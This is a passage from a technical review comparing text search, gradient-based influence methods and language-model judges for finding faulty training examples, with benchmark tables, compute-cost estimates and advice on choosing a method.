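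Scoring all 1.56 million examples with gradients would have taken too long, so each method ranked a shortlist containing every correct example, BM25's top 100, 100 examples with the same answer and 100 random ones. This favors the influence methods, because a real shortlist may not contain the correct examples. A second test used invented facts about numbered entities and varied their wording, for example by calling the same entity "entity-4" and "IV-entity".

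The table gives the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), multiplied by 100. MRR is the average, over the queries, of one divided by the rank of the first correct result. A score of 100 means that the first result was correct for every query.

| Method | Real facts | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.6 | 87.7 |
| TracIn | 48.6 | 100.0 |
| Hidden-state similarity | 64.3 | 99.6 |

BM25 outperformed TracIn on real facts without any tuning, although the researchers had optimised the layers and gradient scaling for TracIn. They say this is because the queries and the Wikipedia sentences often use the same words, and because mT5 may have partly known the facts from pretraining, which leaves little gradient for TracIn to detect. The invented facts removed both problems, and on them 99.5% of TracIn's top ten results were correct, compared with 52% for BM25.

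*FASTTRACK* (2024) shows another weakness of word matching. For the claim that a company's network reached more than 100 million visitors a month, BM25's second result was a sentence that put the figure at over 95 million. BM25 also did much worse on paraphrased text. TracIn similarly missed examples that stated the right fact but framed the question differently.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) separated finding passages that state a fact from finding passages that make the model more likely to give the answer, two goals that earlier comparisons had mixed. They searched all 365 million passages used to pretrain an 8-billion-parameter model. They measured the second goal by taking one further training step on each of the top ten passages and recording the change in the answer's probability.

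| Method | MRR for passages that state the fact | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko text embeddings | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | +0.04% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | +2.11% |

TrackStar, the paper's own method, compares projected gradients by cosine after a curvature correction. It estimates part of that correction from the queries, which reduces the weight of wording they all share. Its passages affected the model 2.5 times as much as BM25's, although fewer of them stated the fact. In a smaller search of Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact raised its probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for TrackStar's choices. These tests measure the effect of one training step at the end of pretraining, which isn't the same as the effect of leaving a passage out from the start.

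The size of the pool greatly affected the results. TRAK had an MRR of 0.401 when it ranked about 300 distracting sentences per fact and 0.001 when it ranked all 19.6 million. Good results on a narrowed pool, including those from the translation experiments, may not hold when a method searches the full corpus.

Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 wrong answers. The top ten results included a passage that supported the answer in only 28.5% of cases, and many of these answers were acceptable alternatives, such as "actor" for the comedian Ricky Gervais. More often, the passages shared only a name or part of one with the question. When the model wrongly gave English as the language of "Présent", one retrieved passage repeated that an entry was "only available in" various languages. Many wrong answers therefore seem to be guesses based on loose associations, with no single false statement to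 delete.

Later tests show that the result depends a lot on the wording. When Jiao and colleagues replaced entities in the training answers, hidden-state similarity and gradient cosine each ranked 63% of the relevant examples in their top 50 with Llama-3.1-8B, twice as many as BM25. But only gradient cosine chose deletions that nearly eliminated the planted answers. This may be chance, or the two methods may have found different examples, some more harmful than others. Berdoz and colleagues used whole sentences written by the model as queries, and their gradient method beat BM25, Gecko and TrackStar.

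Yu and colleagues kept the training procedure fixed and varied one property of the data at a time. BM25 did well throughout because each invented fact contained a distinctive function name or attribute. Repeating a fact hurt EK-FAC less than TRAK, though EK-FAC's recall still fell from 0.70 with one document per fact to 0.45 with 50. Distractor documents that imitated the query reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero. The changed loss and the top-token scoring raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points for six gradient methods. Much of BM25's lead in older comparisons may therefore be due to poor scoring in the gradient methods.

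### Language models that read the examples

Given a training example's input and target, a language model can judge whether the target is right and suggest a correction. This doesn't require the trained model's gradients, but the judgment can be wrong, and it doesn't show whether the example affected the trained model.

Jiao and colleagues tested how well safety classifiers built from language models could find fewer than 100 unsafe examples hidden among 10,000 harmless conversations. WildGuard, the best of them, had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.827, which fell only slightly, to 0.817, when the harmless data also included safe refusals of harmful requests. OpenAI's moderation tool scored below 0.27 in both tests. With Llama-3.1-8B, adding the refusals lowered the score of hidden-state similarity from 0.989 to 0.585 and that of LESS from 0.627 to 0.372, because a refusal looks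 much like the harmful exchange it avoids.

*AutoDataBench* (Yuan, Li et al., 2026) set a harder task, in which language models had to work out for themselves what was wrong with a dataset. Each of the dataset's 40,001 examples contains a user's request, descriptions of the available software tools and, if a tool is needed, the correct call. The researchers corrupted 42% of the examples, some of them more than once.

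| Corruption | Times applied |
|---|---|
| Number or true/false value turned into text | 1,516 |
| Argument deleted | 4,139 |
| Argument borrowed from another tool | 2,617 |
| Tool description made inconsistent with the call | 1,910 |
| Call changed to a similar but wrong tool | 3,132 |
| Argument value replaced with another of the same type | 4,140 |
| Request replaced with another for the same tool | 4,263 |

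A program can detect many of the first four by comparing the call with the tool's description, but the last two usually pass that check. For example, a request for the weather in Paris might be paired with a valid call for the weather in Rome, the same sort of error as a wrong month.

Seven language models each had three attempts to build a better training set of up to 16,000 examples. They could write code and use a small language model and an embedding model for bulk work, but they were not allowed to go through the data example by example themselves. After each submission, a fixed program fine-tuned Qwen2-1.5B on the data and returned the fine-tuned model's test score. Each attempt was limited to 24 hours on one GPU and 20 training rounds.

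| Training data | Main test | Separate test |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the corrupted data | 70.45 | 55.18 |
| Data built by the seven language models | 80.82–81.98 | 57.26–59.44 |
| Sample of the data before corruption | 81.65 | 60.23 |

On the main test, the repaired data was about as good as data that had never been corrupted. This comparison slightly overstates how well the language models did, because the researchers report each attempt's best round on the same test that guided it. On the separate test, which they did not use to choose the best round, a gap of one to three points remained.

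Most of the improvement came from trial and error. The first submissions averaged 73.2, not far above the random sample, and the best ones averaged 81.3. In one successful attempt, GLM-5.2 identified arguments as a frequent source of mistakes, then converted numbers stored as text back into numbers while leaving identification codes unchanged. The scores don't show how many faults the models found. About 23,000 examples were never corrupted, so a model could also do well by picking clean examples and balancing the types of request.

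Yuan and colleagues did not run an influence method, so how one would have performed is an inference. On the main test, influence scores could add very little, because the results already match those from clean data. They might reduce the number of training rounds by identifying the most harmful examples earlier. Wrong argument values would probably be hard to find with influence scores, as are other single wrong tokens in long targets. A language model that compares the request with the call can detect the conflict directly and correct it.

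The same approach should work for sentence pairs, and a judge that handles both languages well should flag a translation that changes August to January. There seems to be no direct comparison of language-model judges and influence scores on parallel text. Judges will probably be least reliable for languages such as Lombard, where clean text is scarce and filtering is most needed. The judge in Rosser and Lee's test found nearly all the bad financial advice, but that advice was easy to recognise from the text.

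### The cost of searching 100 million pairs

Suppose a translation model has 100 million parameters and its corpus has 100 million sentence pairs, each with 30 source tokens and 30 target tokens. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token that the parameter processes. Half of the parameters process the source and half process the target, so one pair takes about 2 × 100 million × 30 = 6 billion operations. Computing a gradient takes three times as many.

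Assume also that a GPU performs 10¹⁴ operations per second on large batches, but only a fifth as many when it has to keep each pair's gradient separate. The influence search uses five checkpoints. Its queries are ready in advance, so the program can discard each gradient after scoring it. The judge is an 8-billion-parameter language model that reads 200 tokens per pair, including the instructions.

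| Search | GPU time |
|---|---|
| Loss for every pair, one forward pass | 1.7 hours |
| Gradients for every pair at five checkpoints | 125 hours |
| Text search, then gradients for 100,000 pairs | 7.5 minutes |
| Loss for every pair, then gradients for 1 million pairs | 2.9 hours |
| Language-model judge for every pair | 890 hours |
| Text search, then the judge for 100,000 pairs | 53 minutes |

The text search runs on CPUs, so it adds no GPU time. Actual speeds could easily be several times higher or lower, so the ratios are more useful than the hours.

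Keeping the gradients for future queries would also require a lot of storage. At two bytes per number, full gradients would take up 20 petabytes per checkpoint. Compressed to 8,192 numbers each, they would take up 1.6 terabytes per checkpoint, or 8.2 terabytes for all five. Chang and colleagues kept 65,536 numbers for each of their 365 million passages, and their index took up 87 terabytes.

A shortlist reduces computation by a factor of up to a thousand, but the second stage can't recover harmful pairs that the first stage missed. If the shortlist contains 60% of them, recall can't exceed 60%. For the August error, a search for the German word would keep every relevant pair. A shortlist of high-loss pairs could miss most of them, because the model has learned the error and those pairs may have low loss. Checking a random sample from outside the shortlist gives a rough estimate of what it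 leaves out.

Retraining may take more compute than any of these searches except the full run of the judge. One pass of training over the corpus would take about five hours at the assumed speed, so a five-pass run would take 25 hours. A repair with three seeds and a matched random control needs nine runs, which would take 225 hours. A full influence search that prevents one failed repair saves more compute than it uses, but a shortlist will usually give the same benefit with much less compute.

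### Which method to use

If the fault has a visible pattern, such as a month, a product name or a target identical to its source, a regular expression or an equality check is the best tool. It finds the whole group at once, so there is no cut-off to choose, and reading 50 matches shows whether the pattern is too broad. Influence scores are useful only when nobody has guessed the pattern yet, and the first 20 or 30 results are then enough to reveal it.

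Finding faults that share no wording, such as half-translated sentences or invented details, requires comparing the input with the target. A language-model judge is a good first choice if it is reliable in the languages and subject involved. Running it on a few thousand random examples gives an estimate of how common the fault is before a larger search. If the judge finds many faulty examples but it is unclear which ones matter, a contrastive influence query can rank them by their likely effect on the reported error.

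A translation filter or a quality classifier is enough to find data that is low quality in general. Jiao and colleagues compared ways of choosing pretraining data for a 1-billion-parameter model and averaged its scores on seven tasks. The model scored 50.63 with data chosen by a classifier for educational value, 50.26 with gradient cosine, and 49.83 with random selection. Gradient cosine needed 11 times as much computation as random selection, and the classifier needed 1.07 times as much.

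Influence scores are most worth computing when the cause of an error is unknown. For a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, one can score every example. For a large corpus, the shortlist of examples to score should combine BM25 results, examples with the same wrong target and a random sample, so that it doesn't depend on a single assumption about the cause. If the top-scoring examples share only a topic or a name with the error, the model may be guessing, and adding correct examples is more promising than deleting those examples.
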